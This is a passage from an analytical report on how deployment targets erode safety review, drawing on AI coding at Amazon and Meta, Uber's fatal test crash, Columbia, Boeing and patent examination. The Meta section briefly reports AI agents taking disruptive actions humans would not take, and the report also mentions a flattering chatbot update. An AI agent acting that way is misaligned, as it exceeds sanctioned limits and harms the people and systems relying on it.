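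Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer had followed bad advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also said that the newspaper had corrected some of its first claims.

The deletion proves little, because an author might remove a sentence that is embarrassing or wrong. The two accounts also use different terms. A change that an engineer makes by hand on an AI tool's advice is AI-assisted but not AI-written, so Amazon's denial does not rule out what the first version of the document described. But if AI was involved in only one of the four incidents, it can't explain most of that week's trouble.

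Amazon also disputes the Financial Times's account of the remedy. The newspaper reported that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. Internal documents obtained by Business Insider describe a broader measure. According to NDTV, Amazon began a 90-day reset covering about 335 "Tier-1" systems that can directly affect customers. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, announced temporary practices that would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of the retail business. If a rule applied to every change in those systems, it would slow AI-assisted work without singling it out, and both the documents and Amazon's denial could be accurate.

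Extra approvals of either kind take up senior engineers' time. Suppose five junior engineers each submit eight changes a week to a critical system, and each change takes a senior colleague half an hour to check. The checks take 20 hours a week, or half of one senior engineer's time. If AI tools double the number of changes, the checks take up that engineer's whole week.

Meanwhile, Amazon cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025 and 16,000 more in January 2026. Several engineers told the Financial Times that they had to handle more urgent incidents every day because of the cuts. Amazon disputes that the cuts caused more disruption. A record of how many changes each senior engineer had to approve before and after the cuts would help settle the question, but the available reports contain only the engineers' impressions and the company's denial.

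Amazon responded to the outages by asking for more review, at least for a time, but it is harder to tell whether they changed its attitude to targets. In an October 2026 memo, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, Terkowitz (2026) told the company's engineers that measures such as token use, adoption of AI tools and numbers of code changes were "deeply flawed" and could do harm as targets. He named higher costs and needless complexity as the harms, but not outages. He also wrote that these measures correlate well with the results that matter, and Osmonbekov reports that he encouraged managers to compare their heaviest and lightest users of AI. Amazon sells AI coding tools and presents the memo as a model for its customers, so it has a commercial reason to keep recommending those tools.

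### Incidents and safety staff at Meta

Meta's leaked internal figures on code and incidents are more credible than a vendor's because they were not written for customers, although whoever leaked them chose what to leak. Major incidents rose by 40%, slightly more than new features did, but incidents per code change fell by more than half because the number of changes more than tripled. Comparing incidents with features better shows what users got in return for the risk, since most of the added changes never reached them as features.

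The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%* adds that the time staff spent dealing with major incidents rose by 70%. The average incident therefore took about a fifth more time than before. As in the capability trap, staff could not spend those extra hours on review or on fixing the causes of the incidents. Infrastructure teams had warned in March of reliability problems, and according to an internal post in April, unchecked AI agents were taking "large-scale, disruptive actions that humans are unlikely to execute". Meta declined to comment on the data.

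Reuters could not determine why Mark Zuckerberg called off the second wave of job cuts in May. By then employees were in open revolt and internal data suggested that the agents were not delivering the expected productivity gains, so the incidents were at most one reason among several.

Meta employees told The Pragmatic Engineer that code changes written by AI and checked only by another AI had become very common. Instagram's trust and safety team also lost around half its staff to layoffs and to data labelling, which is preparing examples for training AI models. If these accounts are right, Meta moved some staff from safety work to training new models, so the two competed directly for people. The accounts do not tie the transfers to the targets for using AI in coding.

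### What automated code review changes

Many reviewers have responded to the extra volume by using AI themselves. Only 1% of the respondents in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) had no experience of AI review, and many of those interviewed said they needed it to keep up. The study compared four measures of people's use of AI review, or exposure to it, with their difficulty handling the volume of changes. The results did not support the idea that AI review eliminates this difficulty. The tools may still help, because the most overloaded reviewers may be the first to adopt them and might be worse off without them.

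Automated review can also increase the number of code changes to review. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) examined software projects that adopted the AI reviewer in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant sold by Microsoft. Submissions from people rose by about 8% and those from bots by about 5%, relative to projects without such a tool. People submitted many more changes in the first month, while the increase from bots was steady and lasting.

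Reviewers can easily handle an 8% increase in changes if the tool saves them much time. A team with 40 hours a week to review 100 changes, at half an hour each, has a coverage ratio of 0.8. If an AI reviewer brings in eight more changes a week, the ratio still rises as long as the tool cuts the time per change by more than about two minutes. If it cuts the time to 20 minutes, the ratio rises to 1.11 and the team can do all its reviews properly. These savings must be net of the time people spend checking the AI's comments, some of which will be wrong.

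Automatic approval has a larger effect on the ratio. If the team lets software approve 60 of the 108 changes and still spends half an hour on each of the others, it needs 24 hours and its ratio is 1.67. The ratio rises because the team has decided that 60 changes no longer need a human reviewer, and it doesn't show whether that decision was sound. Little is lost if the software approves only spelling corrections and routine updates, but if it also approves changes to login systems, the team may be missing its most dangerous faults even though it has plenty of spare time.

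Some companies may soon be unable to have engineers read all new code line by line. In its October 2026 filing for a stock market listing, Anthropic reported that each of its engineers contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024, and that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. An engineer who spent an hour a day in 2024 reading colleagues' code line by line would need over 45 hours a day to read it all now, and no plausible amount of hiring would make up the difference.

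Anthropic sells Claude and was about to sell shares, so it had an incentive to publish a large figure. An earlier figure was much lower. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The two figures may not be comparable, because the 45-fold figure may be an average raised by a few very heavy users of AI rather than a measure of the typical engineer. The amount of code is also a poor measure of work. In a poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated only about four times as much output. If reviewers could check what a change is supposed to do and leave the individual lines to software, their workload might grow closer to fourfold than 45-fold.

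Four times the review load would still overwhelm a team that did not grow, and if software checks the individual lines of code, everyone depends on how well it does so. Queue times and approval counts can't measure that, since software that approved every change immediately would score perfectly on both. Testing the software on code with planted faults would be a better measure.

### The Pentagon's AI goals and its testing office

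In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, issued an AI strategy telling his department to become an "AI-first" fighting force. The strategy calls for the department to be able to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release, and it set up projects with demanding schedules and monthly progress reports. One of them, GenAI.mil, opened in December 2025 as a platform to give about three million military and civilian staff access to commercial AI models. By February 2026 the department was reporting more than a million unique users, over a third of the intended number, although some may have logged in only once.

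The strategy justifies the department's hurry by describing military AI as a race and arguing that moving too slowly is more dangerous than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not fully do what its users intend. This argument is serious if a rival is likely to field better systems first, because soldiers can also die for lack of equipment that is still in testing. It is weaker for a system whose faults would show only in combat.

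Eight months before the strategy, Hegseth had cut the staff of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation from 94 people to 46 and ended its contractor support. Congress created the office in 1983 to judge independently whether new weapons work under realistic conditions. The armed services run most of the tests, while the office approves their test plans for major programmes and reports on the results. If the number of programmes stayed the same, each remaining employee would have to cover about twice as many, even without counting the lost contractors.

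In a May 2025 memo, Hegseth justified the cut by citing an internal review that had found redundant and non-essential functions beyond what the law required. He argued that these functions made it harder for the department to get the best systems to its forces quickly. The department expected the cut to save more than $300 million a year. If much of the office's work duplicated the services' own testing, the loss of staff would overstate the loss of useful review.

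The memo does not mention a goal for AI adoption, and the 30-day goal and GenAI.mil both came later. They could have caused the cut only if officials were already planning them, and there is no public record of this. The office deals mainly with weapons and other major systems, so a million people using chatbots for office work would add little to its workload. The cut and the AI goals came at around the same time and both reflect a wish for speed, but there is no public evidence that one led to the other.

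The strategy itself links speed and testing more clearly. It lists testing and certification among the possible obstacles to rapid deployment, and it creates a board that can waive requirements not set by law. A list of the tests this board waived, with the deadline each project was trying to meet, would show directly whether the goals were reducing review. The department could also publish how many programmes each tester covers and how long test plans wait for approval. Counts of the faults testers report could be misleading, because an office with half its staff may well report fewer faults even if the weapons have just as many.

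## Accident investigations: Uber's test car and the Columbia shuttle

After a fatal accident, official investigators can often demand records, question managers formally and reconstruct events second by second. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, studied the car's sensor data and video of the woman behind the wheel, and police used warrants to get her streaming records. The NTSB released over 400 pages of evidence before its final hearing, which let outsiders check its reasoning, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, killing its crew of seven, investigators examined more than 30,000 documents and held more than 200 formal interviews, according to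 the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Executive Summary*.

Investigators still depend partly on the organisation they are investigating. Uber's software was proprietary, and a former NTSB chair said in Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022) that everyone needed the company to share its findings.

A bigger weakness is that an accident investigation starts from a failure. Suppose 20 companies test self-driving cars with the same ambitious mileage goals, and one has a fatal crash. Studying only that company can make the goal look like the cause, even though the other 19 had the same goal and no fatal crash. Hindsight adds to the problem, because once people know the outcome, they notice the warning that came true more than the warnings that did not.

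### Uber's goals in Arizona

Uber set up its Advanced Technologies Group in 2015 to develop a self-driving car. By March 2018 its centre in Tempe had 40 test cars, 254 operators and 16 supervisors, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The cars drove themselves along mapped routes while an operator watched the road, ready to take over. The operators were therefore reviewing safety while the cars were in use, and supervisors could check on them by watching video from a camera facing the driver's seat.

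The NTSB's findings mention no mileage goal or launch date. The evidence for both comes from the press. Former employees told Wired that throughout 2017 company leaders pressed operators to "crush miles", first hundreds of thousands and then millions. Jonathan Barentine, who trained the operators, called these volume targets "purposely outrageous". By late 2017 Uber was boasting of 84,000 miles a week. Autofile (2018), summarising a New York Times investigation, described mounting pressure to meet an end-of-2018 deadline for offering a driverless service.

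Uber's cars still needed a great deal of human help. Uber was struggling to reach 13 miles per intervention in Arizona, while Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving project, reported nearly 5,600 in California (Wakabayshi, 2018, *Uber's self-driving cars were struggling before Arizona crash*). The companies may have counted interventions differently, and they drove on different roads. But at one intervention every 13 miles, a fleet covering 84,000 miles a week would need about 6,500 interventions, each requiring an attentive operator.

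### From two operators to one

Until the autumn of 2017 each car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. In September and October Uber gave both jobs to one person, after installing a tablet that made recording easier. Uber told the NTSB that using one operator per car allowed it to increase the number of test vehicles. Business Insider's *Uber removed the second backup driver from its self-driving cars* reports that two operators could now log twice as many miles.

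Uber's switch from two operators per car to one is the most direct evidence from either accident that a wish for volume reduced the resources for review, because Uber got more driving by halving the operator hours for each mile. The company told Wired that cost was not a factor, but it could have wanted more miles without wanting to save money. Some employees had raised safety concerns about the change, according to Fortune (2018). Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, used two operators per car (Fortune, 2019).

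Cutting the number of operators from two to one did not necessarily halve the attention on the road. One software engineer told Business Insider that the remaining operator's extra work was like watching a phone 10% to 15% of the time. The NTSB concluded that the change increased the operator's workload and removed a layer of protection.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit Elaine Herzberg at 39 miles an hour as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. The operator's phone was streaming a television show, and she had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, including about five of the last six seconds. The added recording work did not distract her, because she had not touched the tablet for 19 minutes. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and begin to react.

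A second person in the car might have seen Herzberg or kept the operator off her phone. Two other operators, whom Uber had fired for taking photographs at work, told Wired that they would not have taken them with a colleague in the car. Their explanation is plausible, though they had a reason to blame the company. However, when Uber used two-person crews, the second person spent part of the trip looking at a laptop and so might also have missed Herzberg.

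### Checks that Uber rarely made

Uber's supervisors seldom watched video of the operators, and the company could not document how often they did. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, fired nine and retrained the rest. The NTSB found no evidence that, before the crash, anyone had reviewed video of the operator involved.

Wired attributes the lack of checks to busy schedules and the rapid growth in mileage, and Barentine recalled that managers' ride-alongs also seemed to become less frequent. But lack of time doesn't fully explain the missing checks, because with about 16 operators per supervisor, watching 15 minutes of video of each one would have taken a supervisor four hours a week. Another supervisor said the company did not monitor operators live because it didn't want them to feel spied on.

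Uber's self-driving group had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. The head of operations had to act as safety manager despite having no experience in the field. The same person was therefore responsible for keeping the cars on the road and for deciding when that was too dangerous.

Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving truck division, warned executives in an email that operators seemed poorly trained and had damaged cars nearly every other day in February. He asked Uber to put a second operator back in each car, and wrote that a much smaller fleet would make an accident less likely. *Uber Reportedly Warned of Self-Driving Car Crashes Before April Fatality* (Sherman, 2018) describes the email, which was leaked. Miller's warning is better evidence than interviews from years later, because he wrote it before the crash.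 But executives may have received other, unpublished warnings that were not followed by accidents.

### The disabled brakes

The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. Its software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, and later as a bicycle, switching several times. With each switch it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. Uber had also not programmed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The software identified the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but did nothing for one second, a delay Uber had built in to avoid braking for false alarms and to let the operator take over. After the delay, it would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether. It calculated that braking could not, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown.

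Uber had also set the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to switch off whenever the self-driving system was on. Volvo, which made the car, simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. Volvo's braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three.

Both companies told the NTSB that the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and that the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Employees told Business Insider that another motive was to impress Uber's chief executive on a ride planned for around April. Both explanations could be true, and neither involves the mileage goals. Engineers later resolved the technical conflict by changing the radar frequency of Uber's system and giving the brakes rules for choosing between commands.

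### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash, a week before Arizona's governor suspended its permission. It resumed nine months later on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 miles an hour. Each car again carried two people. A new camera system sounded a chime and notified a supervisor when the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds. Uber kept Volvo's emergency braking on and removed the one-second delay.

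Uber also set up a safety department independent of the development and testing teams, and allowed any employee to request a halt to testing. According to Wired, it postponed the launch of its driverless taxi from 2018 to 2022. Uber cut its volume and spent more on review only after a death that made news around the world. It had not brought back the second operator in response to the 18 phone violations.

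### A fixed date and a shrinking budget

Before the Columbia accident, NASA's goal was to launch Node 2, a section of the International Space Station, on 19 February 2004, a date it had agreed with Congress in 2001, according to SlashGear's *The Columbia Disaster*. The date worked much like a volume target, because shuttles had to deliver other parts and supplies on time, and every delayed launch disrupted the station's assembly. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) calls the date an artificial requirement that put the shuttle programme under intense schedule pressure.

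Over the previous decade the shuttle programme's budget had lost 40% of its purchasing power, partly because NASA took money from it to cover the space station's cost overruns. NASA cut the shuttle workforce and handed some responsibilities, including safety oversight, to contractors. The board traces these cuts to the end of the Cold War, which removed the main political reason for funding human space flight. Most of them came before the Node 2 date was set, and the date did not cause them. The board criticises NASA for not reducing its ambitions to match its budget. With 40% less money, an agency would have to fly six times instead of ten to spend as much on each flight as before.

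NASA believed it had become more efficient. In September 2001, a senior official testified that the agency had cut the shuttle's risk by more than a factor of five.

### Foam that became normal

Insulating foam covered the shuttle's external fuel tank. The original design rules did not allow the tank to shed debris, because a light press of a thumbnail could mark parts of the shuttle's heat protection. Yet photographs show foam coming off on 65 of the 79 flights with usable images, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003). As shuttles kept landing safely, staff came to treat the damage as a maintenance job, which fits Rasmussen's account of drift.

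In October 2002 a piece of foam roughly 12 inches long broke off the fuel tank during a launch of the shuttle Atlantis and damaged an attachment ring on one of the rocket boosters. A group of photo analysts recommended classifying the loss as an in-flight anomaly, which would have required NASA to fix the problem or show that it was harmless before the next launch. NASA had used that classification for every earlier loss it had noticed from the same part of the tank. This time managers asked only for a report by 5 December, although the next launch was due on 10 November. They later postponed the report until after Columbia's flight.

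Managers could therefore keep to the launch schedule by changing how they classified a problem, without cutting anyone's review time. The board found that the Node 2 goal encouraged them to keep flying, and that years of safe landings had conditioned them not to see foam as a danger. Either reason could have led them to keep flying, so that decision doesn't show how much the launch date mattered.

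### The missing images

When Columbia took off on 16 January 2003, foam from its fuel tank hit the left wing. Launch film showed the impact but not the damage. Engineers and others working on the flight made three requests for images of the wing in orbit, which military satellites or telescopes might have supplied. Managers cancelled or did not pursue these requests. The engineers needed images to prove that the damage was serious enough to justify taking images.

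According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, managers' belief that foam could not hurt the shuttle and the need to stay on schedule outweighed the engineers' concerns. Managers also assumed that nothing could be done for the crew if the wing was badly damaged. The board worked out a rescue plan and a repair plan, either of which might have brought the crew home.

A larger team of engineers would probably have asked for the same images. Like the staff who objected to OpenAI's flattering chatbot update, the reviewers lacked the power to change the decision.

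### Safety staff who depended on the programme

After the shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, the presidential commission that investigated recommended that NASA set up a safety office that was independent of its programmes and had direct authority across the agency. NASA created the office but did not give it that authority. Each space flight centre kept its own safety organisation, which reported to the centre's director.

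The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the safety organisation relied on the shuttle programme for its resources and could not carry out detailed analyses of its own. Cost and schedule pressure could therefore affect its advice even if nobody intended it to, and a cut to the shuttle's budget could also reduce funding for safety review. The board recommended a separate technical authority, funded directly by headquarters, with no responsibility for cost or schedule.

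Adding safety staff under the old arrangement would have increased review capacity without making the reviewers more independent. Uber's arrangement was more extreme, since one person had both jobs.

### The two accidents and the four links

Uber itself attributed the loss of the second operator to a larger fleet, which supports the link between deployment targets and safety resources. Evidence for this link is weaker at NASA, where politics and the space station's cost overruns had shrunk the budget. The Node 2 launch date made it harder for NASA to respond to the smaller budget by flying less.

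Neither accident clearly shows whether fewer resources made safety review worse. Uber's remaining operator wasn't watching the road, but we can't know whether a second operator would have changed the outcome. At NASA, the most damaging failures were managers' decisions, and the board does not show that more staff would have changed them.

Both investigations provide their strongest evidence on how poor review led to harm, because investigators could trace the physical events. Braking tests indicate that an attentive operator could have stopped Uber's car in time, but images of Columbia's wing would have given NASA only a chance to attempt a rescue.

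The accidents also show that harm can change a target for a while. The Challenger commission criticised the "relentless pressure" to increase the number of flights and told NASA to set a flight rate that its resources could support. A later limit on Boeing's aircraft production followed the same idea. NASA did not fly the shuttle again for 32 months and stopped launching private satellites. Yet the Columbia board concluded that schedule pressure and a silent safety organisation had returned by the eve of the Columbia accident. Uber's caution might also have faded if the company had kept its programme, but it sold the division within three years of the crash.

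Several causes had nothing to do with targets. The NTSB named the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause of the Tempe crash, and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. It also cited weak state oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross there at night, possibly while impaired by methamphetamine. People are bad at supervising machines that rarely fail, whether or not their employer has a mileage goal. Visual Expert, a commentator's website, argues that the NTSB contradicted its own analysis of this problem by blaming the operator. Columbia's vulnerable design dated from compromises made in 1972, and NASA had never fully understood why the foam came off. A shuttle on a lighter flight schedule could have suffered the same damage, though NASA would have had more time between flights to investigate.

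### Organisations that had no accident

The Columbia board noticed that its evidence on foam loss was skewed by which flights had been photographed. Five of the seven known cases in which foam broke off the same part of the tank were on Columbia's flights, which suggested a pattern that NASA had overlooked. Cameras had photographed that part on 26 of Columbia's 28 flights but on only 14 of the shuttle Discovery's 30, so people were more likely to notice a loss when Columbia flew. Based on Columbia's share of the photographed flights, we would expect it to have two or three of the seven cases. The difference in photography therefore explains some of the excess, and chance could explain the rest.

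Investigators look much harder at the goals of organisations that have had accidents. To find out whether mileage goals made test cars more dangerous, a researcher would need data on goals, miles driven, operators per car and video checks from every company, including companies with no deaths. When the NTSB reported in 2019, 62 developers had permits to test in California, but only 16 developers had submitted the voluntary federal safety report, and those reports varied widely in detail.

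Deaths are also too rare to be useful for comparing a few dozen programmes. The share of time operators spend looking away from the road would be a better measure, because it can be recorded on trips where nothing goes wrong. On her first loop that night, the Tempe operator looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road, and nobody was hurt. Uber could have reviewed a random sample of video from before and after it removed the second operator. If operators had looked away just as often when they worked in pairs, the case against the change would be weaker.

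The shuttle had no close equivalent. The board compared NASA with the US Navy's submarine and nuclear reactor programmes, but it chose them for their good safety records, so it was comparing a known failure with known successes. A fairer test would compare the shuttle's own 113 flights with each other. Engineers who did not know how each flight ended could judge managers' pre-launch decisions, and a researcher could then check whether the worst decisions came when the schedule was tightest. If managers had accepted as many problems when they had months to spare, the Node 2 date would matter less than the board thought.

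## Attempts to tie volume to review capacity

After the Challenger accident, investigators told NASA to fly the shuttle only as often as its resources could support. In January 2024 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) placed a similar limit on Boeing but chose the number itself, capping 737 MAX production at 38 aircraft a month. Other organisations limit what each person may submit, pay for more reviewers, or stop releases once too many faults appear.

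### Boeing's production limit

On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused emergency exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 six minutes after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Eight of the 177 people on board suffered minor injuries, according to CBS News. The four bolts that should have held the plug in place were missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft.

Boeing workers opened the door plug on 18 September 2023 to repair rivets, which meant removing the bolts, and someone closed it the next day. AvGeekery reports that nobody made the record Boeing required when staff removed a part. Only certain technicians were supposed to open or close these plugs, and none was at work when someone closed this one. Without the record, no quality inspection took place, according to the NTSB's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout*.

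Extra inspectors might not have helped, because the door plug job was never recorded and so never reached their queue. A coverage ratio based on recorded jobs would have missed it too. AirlineRatings' *Boeing Blasted in Scathing Report Over Alaska Airlines Door Blowout* (2025) reports that the NTSB's probable cause was Boeing's failure to give factory staff adequate training, guidance and oversight. AVweb's *NTSB Cites Boeing, FAA Shortcomings In Alaska Door Plug Final Report* adds that the NTSB listed the FAA's inadequate oversight and audits as contributing factors. Neither finding includes the pace of production as a cause. Limiting production could give Boeing time and a reason to repair its checks, but it did not itself fix the missing paperwork.

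The FAA and Boeing agreed on six measures of quality, which they monitor every month and use to decide on production increases, according to AirInsight. The measures include employees' proficiency, hours of rework per aircraft and shortages of parts from suppliers, as the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FAA will not allow Boeing to boost 737 MAX production yet* reports. The FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, said that the inspectors at Boeing's factory also had to recommend any increase, according to American Machinist's *FAA Holding Up Boeing’s Production Rate*. In May 2025 Boeing's chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, expected approval for 42 aircraft a month within weeks, but it came in October, so the process seems to have been more than a formality.

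The FAA then allowed 47 a month in March 2026, according to Shepardson and Catchpole's *US FAA certifies Boeing 737 MAX 7 in win for planemaker*. But AviationPros reported the FAA's support for that rate in May, after a final review, and AirInsight's *737 MAX* (2026) describes the March decision as replacing the fixed cap with performance-based oversight. The highest approved rate was still 47 in November 2026. Boeing's new production line in Everett, Washington, also had to pass an FAA audit before it could deliver aircraft, according to Johnsson and Ostrower's *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (2026).

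The limit has often made little difference, because Boeing could not build that many aircraft. Output in 2024 fell well below 38 a month (Fortune, 2025). In November 2026 Boeing was building about 42 a month and expected to reach 47 by early 2027, according to HeadTopics' *Boeing Targets 47 Monthly 737s by Early 2027*. Boeing's wing shop could not keep up, and Ortberg ruled out a rise to 52 before mid-2027.

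Boeing reports better quality. Rework on fuselages from Wichita has fallen by 30% to 40% since Boeing bought the plant there, according to *Boeing leaders discuss production gains and rate plans ahead of air shows* (Crowe, 2026). The company also says it has halved "travelled work", jobs finished after the aircraft has left the station where they should have been done, and credits a common standard for deciding when an aircraft may move. These are Boeing's own figures, and it was also changing its training, suppliers and procedures while inspectors watched more closely, so nobody can tell how much the limit contributed.

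A factory can also improve some of these measures by recording less. Rework hours, for example, fall when workers leave repairs out of the records, as happened with the door plug. Independent inspections make this harder. In July 2026, however, after an eight-month review, the FAA again allowed Boeing to certify its own newly built 737 MAXs and 787s as fit to fly (Walsh, 2026, *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications*). Boeing, which profits from higher output, therefore carries out part of the final check again.

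Lower output gives inspectors more time per aircraft only if the company keeps them. In November Boeing announced that it would cut about 5% of its commercial workforce because lower output had left it overstaffed, according to AviationPros' *Boeing’s Max Deliveries Fall To Lowest Count in a Year* (2026). It is not clear whether the cuts will include inspectors. If a factory reduces output from 47 aircraft to 42 and cuts its inspectors by the same proportion, about 11%, each aircraft gets as much inspection as before.

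### Limits on submissions

arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review, limited each person to two submissions a month in 2026, according to Naito. Its computer-science section had already stopped accepting review articles and position papers that had not passed peer review, citing a surge that it attributed largely to AI-assisted writing. A limit per person is cheap to enforce because nobody has to judge a paper's content to apply it. It is too early to tell how much work it saves.

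Such a limit is also easy to get around. Five co-authors who take turns as the submitter can post ten papers a month. The total can still grow as more people submit, and each paper can get longer. Patent applicants have responded to fees in a similar way. When the European Patent Office began charging extra for applications with many claims (the statements that define what a patent covers), applicants filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection.

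If a company limited each product team to one launch a month, teams would probably pack several changes into each launch. Reviewers would then have fewer but harder cases. OpenAI's GPT-4o update that made the model more flattering combined several changes in this way.

### A cap on the hours of review

Naito's own proposal, Flow-by-Flow, tries to limit the work that submissions create as well as their number. It begins with a score based on things a computer can count, such as a patent application's claims, pages and cited references. Each count is divided by the median for past applications in the field to give a ratio x, and the score is

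max(1, x₁)^w₁ × max(1, x₂)^w₂ × …

The weights w reflect how much each feature adds to review time, and an institution would estimate them from its own records. Because no factor can fall below one, an applicant can't offset a large number of claims with a very short text. With all weights at one, an application with three times the median number of claims and twice the median length scores 6.

Ordinary submissions go straight into the queue. Those that score above a threshold, or exceed the submitter's allowance, must first take a slower route. In Naito's illustration, the submitter waits at an office that checks identity documents, and higher scores mean longer waits. If the threshold were 3 and the base wait two hours, the submitter of the application that scored 6 would wait four hours. Each extra submission requires its own wait, even if software can write 1,000 applications overnight.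 Naito uses waiting to prove that such a route is possible but does not recommend it, partly because waiting would be especially hard on disabled people and those in remote areas.

The cap applies to reviewers' time. An institution might allow 100 hours of review a week and carry unfinished work over to the next. If the score underestimates how hard the applications are, reviewers complete fewer of them that week instead of rushing, and the rest are delayed. If demand keeps compounding, the institution must turn away a growing share of it or let the backlog grow without limit.

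In Naito's simulations, the load first exceeded capacity after a median of eight years with the full design, compared with five for hiring and training alone, and the full design lasted longer in 91% of cases. But these results depend on how quickly submitters learn to write around the score, which nobody has measured. If the score's effect disappeared within about six years, the design outlasted hiring in fewer than half the cases. In the most pessimistic scenario, where the score at first removed only half the load and its effect faded in five years, the design did worse than hiring in 31% of cases and better in 20%. It can do worse because Naito assumes that running it takes resources from hiring.

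Waiting also deters only people who expect to gain little from each submission. Naito calculates that a few hours' wait would not deter someone who expects to earn $10,000 from a submission and can pay another person $30 an hour to wait. A product launch is usually worth far more than $10,000.

The cap on hours would be more useful to an AI company than the wait. If safety reviewers stopped accepting new work once their week was full, executives could see the launches queuing, whereas they can easily overlook hurried reviews. They would then have to hire reviewers, lower the target or openly excuse some launches from review. They could also send cases to software, as Meta did with most of its risk reviews, but that would clear the queue even if the software reviewed them poorly.

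### What extra review time is worth

Adding capacity avoids these queues but costs money. In 2001 the law professor Mark Lemley argued that the US Patent Office was right to examine applications quickly. Few patents matter commercially, so he thought it cheaper to let courts deal with the doubtful ones. He had to guess what further examination would achieve, and assumed that doubling it would reduce litigation costs by 10%.

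In *Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office*, Frakes and Wasserman (2019) used data from 3.9 million applications to estimate that doubling examiners' time would reduce the number of patents granted by 27% and litigation by 44%.

| Effect of doubling examination time | Value per year |
|---|---|
| Cost of the extra examiner hours | $660 million |
| Savings on lawsuits | $491 million |
| Savings on challenges before the Patent Office's appeal board | $112 million |
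| Savings on attorneys' fees during examination | $301 million |

The savings add up to $904 million, more than the extra time would cost. This result depends on a fall in attorneys' fees, which Frakes and Wasserman expect because examiners with more time need fewer rounds of correspondence with applicants. Without that saving, the benefits would be $603 million, less than the cost. But the calculation leaves out the harm that invalid patents do to competitors and consumers, which could be large. The reform would also require about 7.7 million more hours of examination a year, or roughly 3,800 people working 2,000 hours each.

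*Investing in Ex Ante Regulation* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2020) later examined "secondary" drug patents, which cover features such as whether a patient takes a drug as a capsule or a cream. It found that after a promotion reduced an examiner's hours per application, the share of that examiner's secondary patents that the European Patent Office also accepted fell by about ten percentage points. The share rose after the US Patent Office gave every examiner two more hours per application in 2010. That change did not affect who could sign decisions alone, so signing authority can't explain the improvement.

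Giving examiners 50% more time for these applications would cost about $20 million a year and save an estimated $32.2 million in litigation. The 95% interval runs from $4.3 million to $46.5 million, so the savings might not cover the cost. The first version of the study estimated the savings at $44 million. Cheaper generic drugs would also reach patients sooner, a gain to consumers that Frakes and Wasserman value at $3.9 billion. But lower profits might discourage companies from developing new drugs, and the resulting losses could exceed all the gains.

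In both studies the Patent Office pays for the extra time, while most of the savings go to other people. An AI company is in a similar position when a fault would harm its users or the public. It could sensibly refuse to pay for reviews that would be well worth their cost to society.

The source of a review office's funding also matters. In 2016 the Patent Office spent about $4,200 examining an average application but charged large companies only $1,600, according to Frakes and Wasserman's *Decreasing the Patent Office's Incentives to Grant Invalid Patents* (The Hamilton Project, 2017). It made up much of the difference with fees on patents it had granted, which gave it a financial reason to grant more. The paper proposed charging the full cost of examination at the start. The office's income would then rise with the number of applications, regardless of how many it granted.

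An AI company could apply the same principle by charging each product team for safety review before reviewers reach a decision. A review budget that grew with the number of launches could avoid the shortfall in Naito's Proposition 1, provided the company could hire and train reviewers fast enough. Teams might still save money by combining launches or describing a risky feature as a minor update, so reviewers would need to set the fee.

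### Error budgets

Many software companies already use an "error budget", a rule popularised by Google's engineers that stops releases automatically. The team that runs a service agrees in advance how often the service may fail. Once failures exceed that limit, developers may release only urgent fixes until the service is reliable again.

Suppose a service promises that 99.9% of requests will succeed over any four weeks, and it receives ten million requests in that period. Its budget is 10,000 failures. If a faulty release causes 7,000 failures, 3,000 remain. If the next release causes 4,000, the team has overspent its budget and stops releasing new features. Releases resume once enough failures fall outside the four-week period. Developers who want to release quickly therefore have a reason to test carefully, and nobody has to persuade an executive to delay a release. But executives can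 still weaken the rule by granting exceptions or choosing a generous budget.

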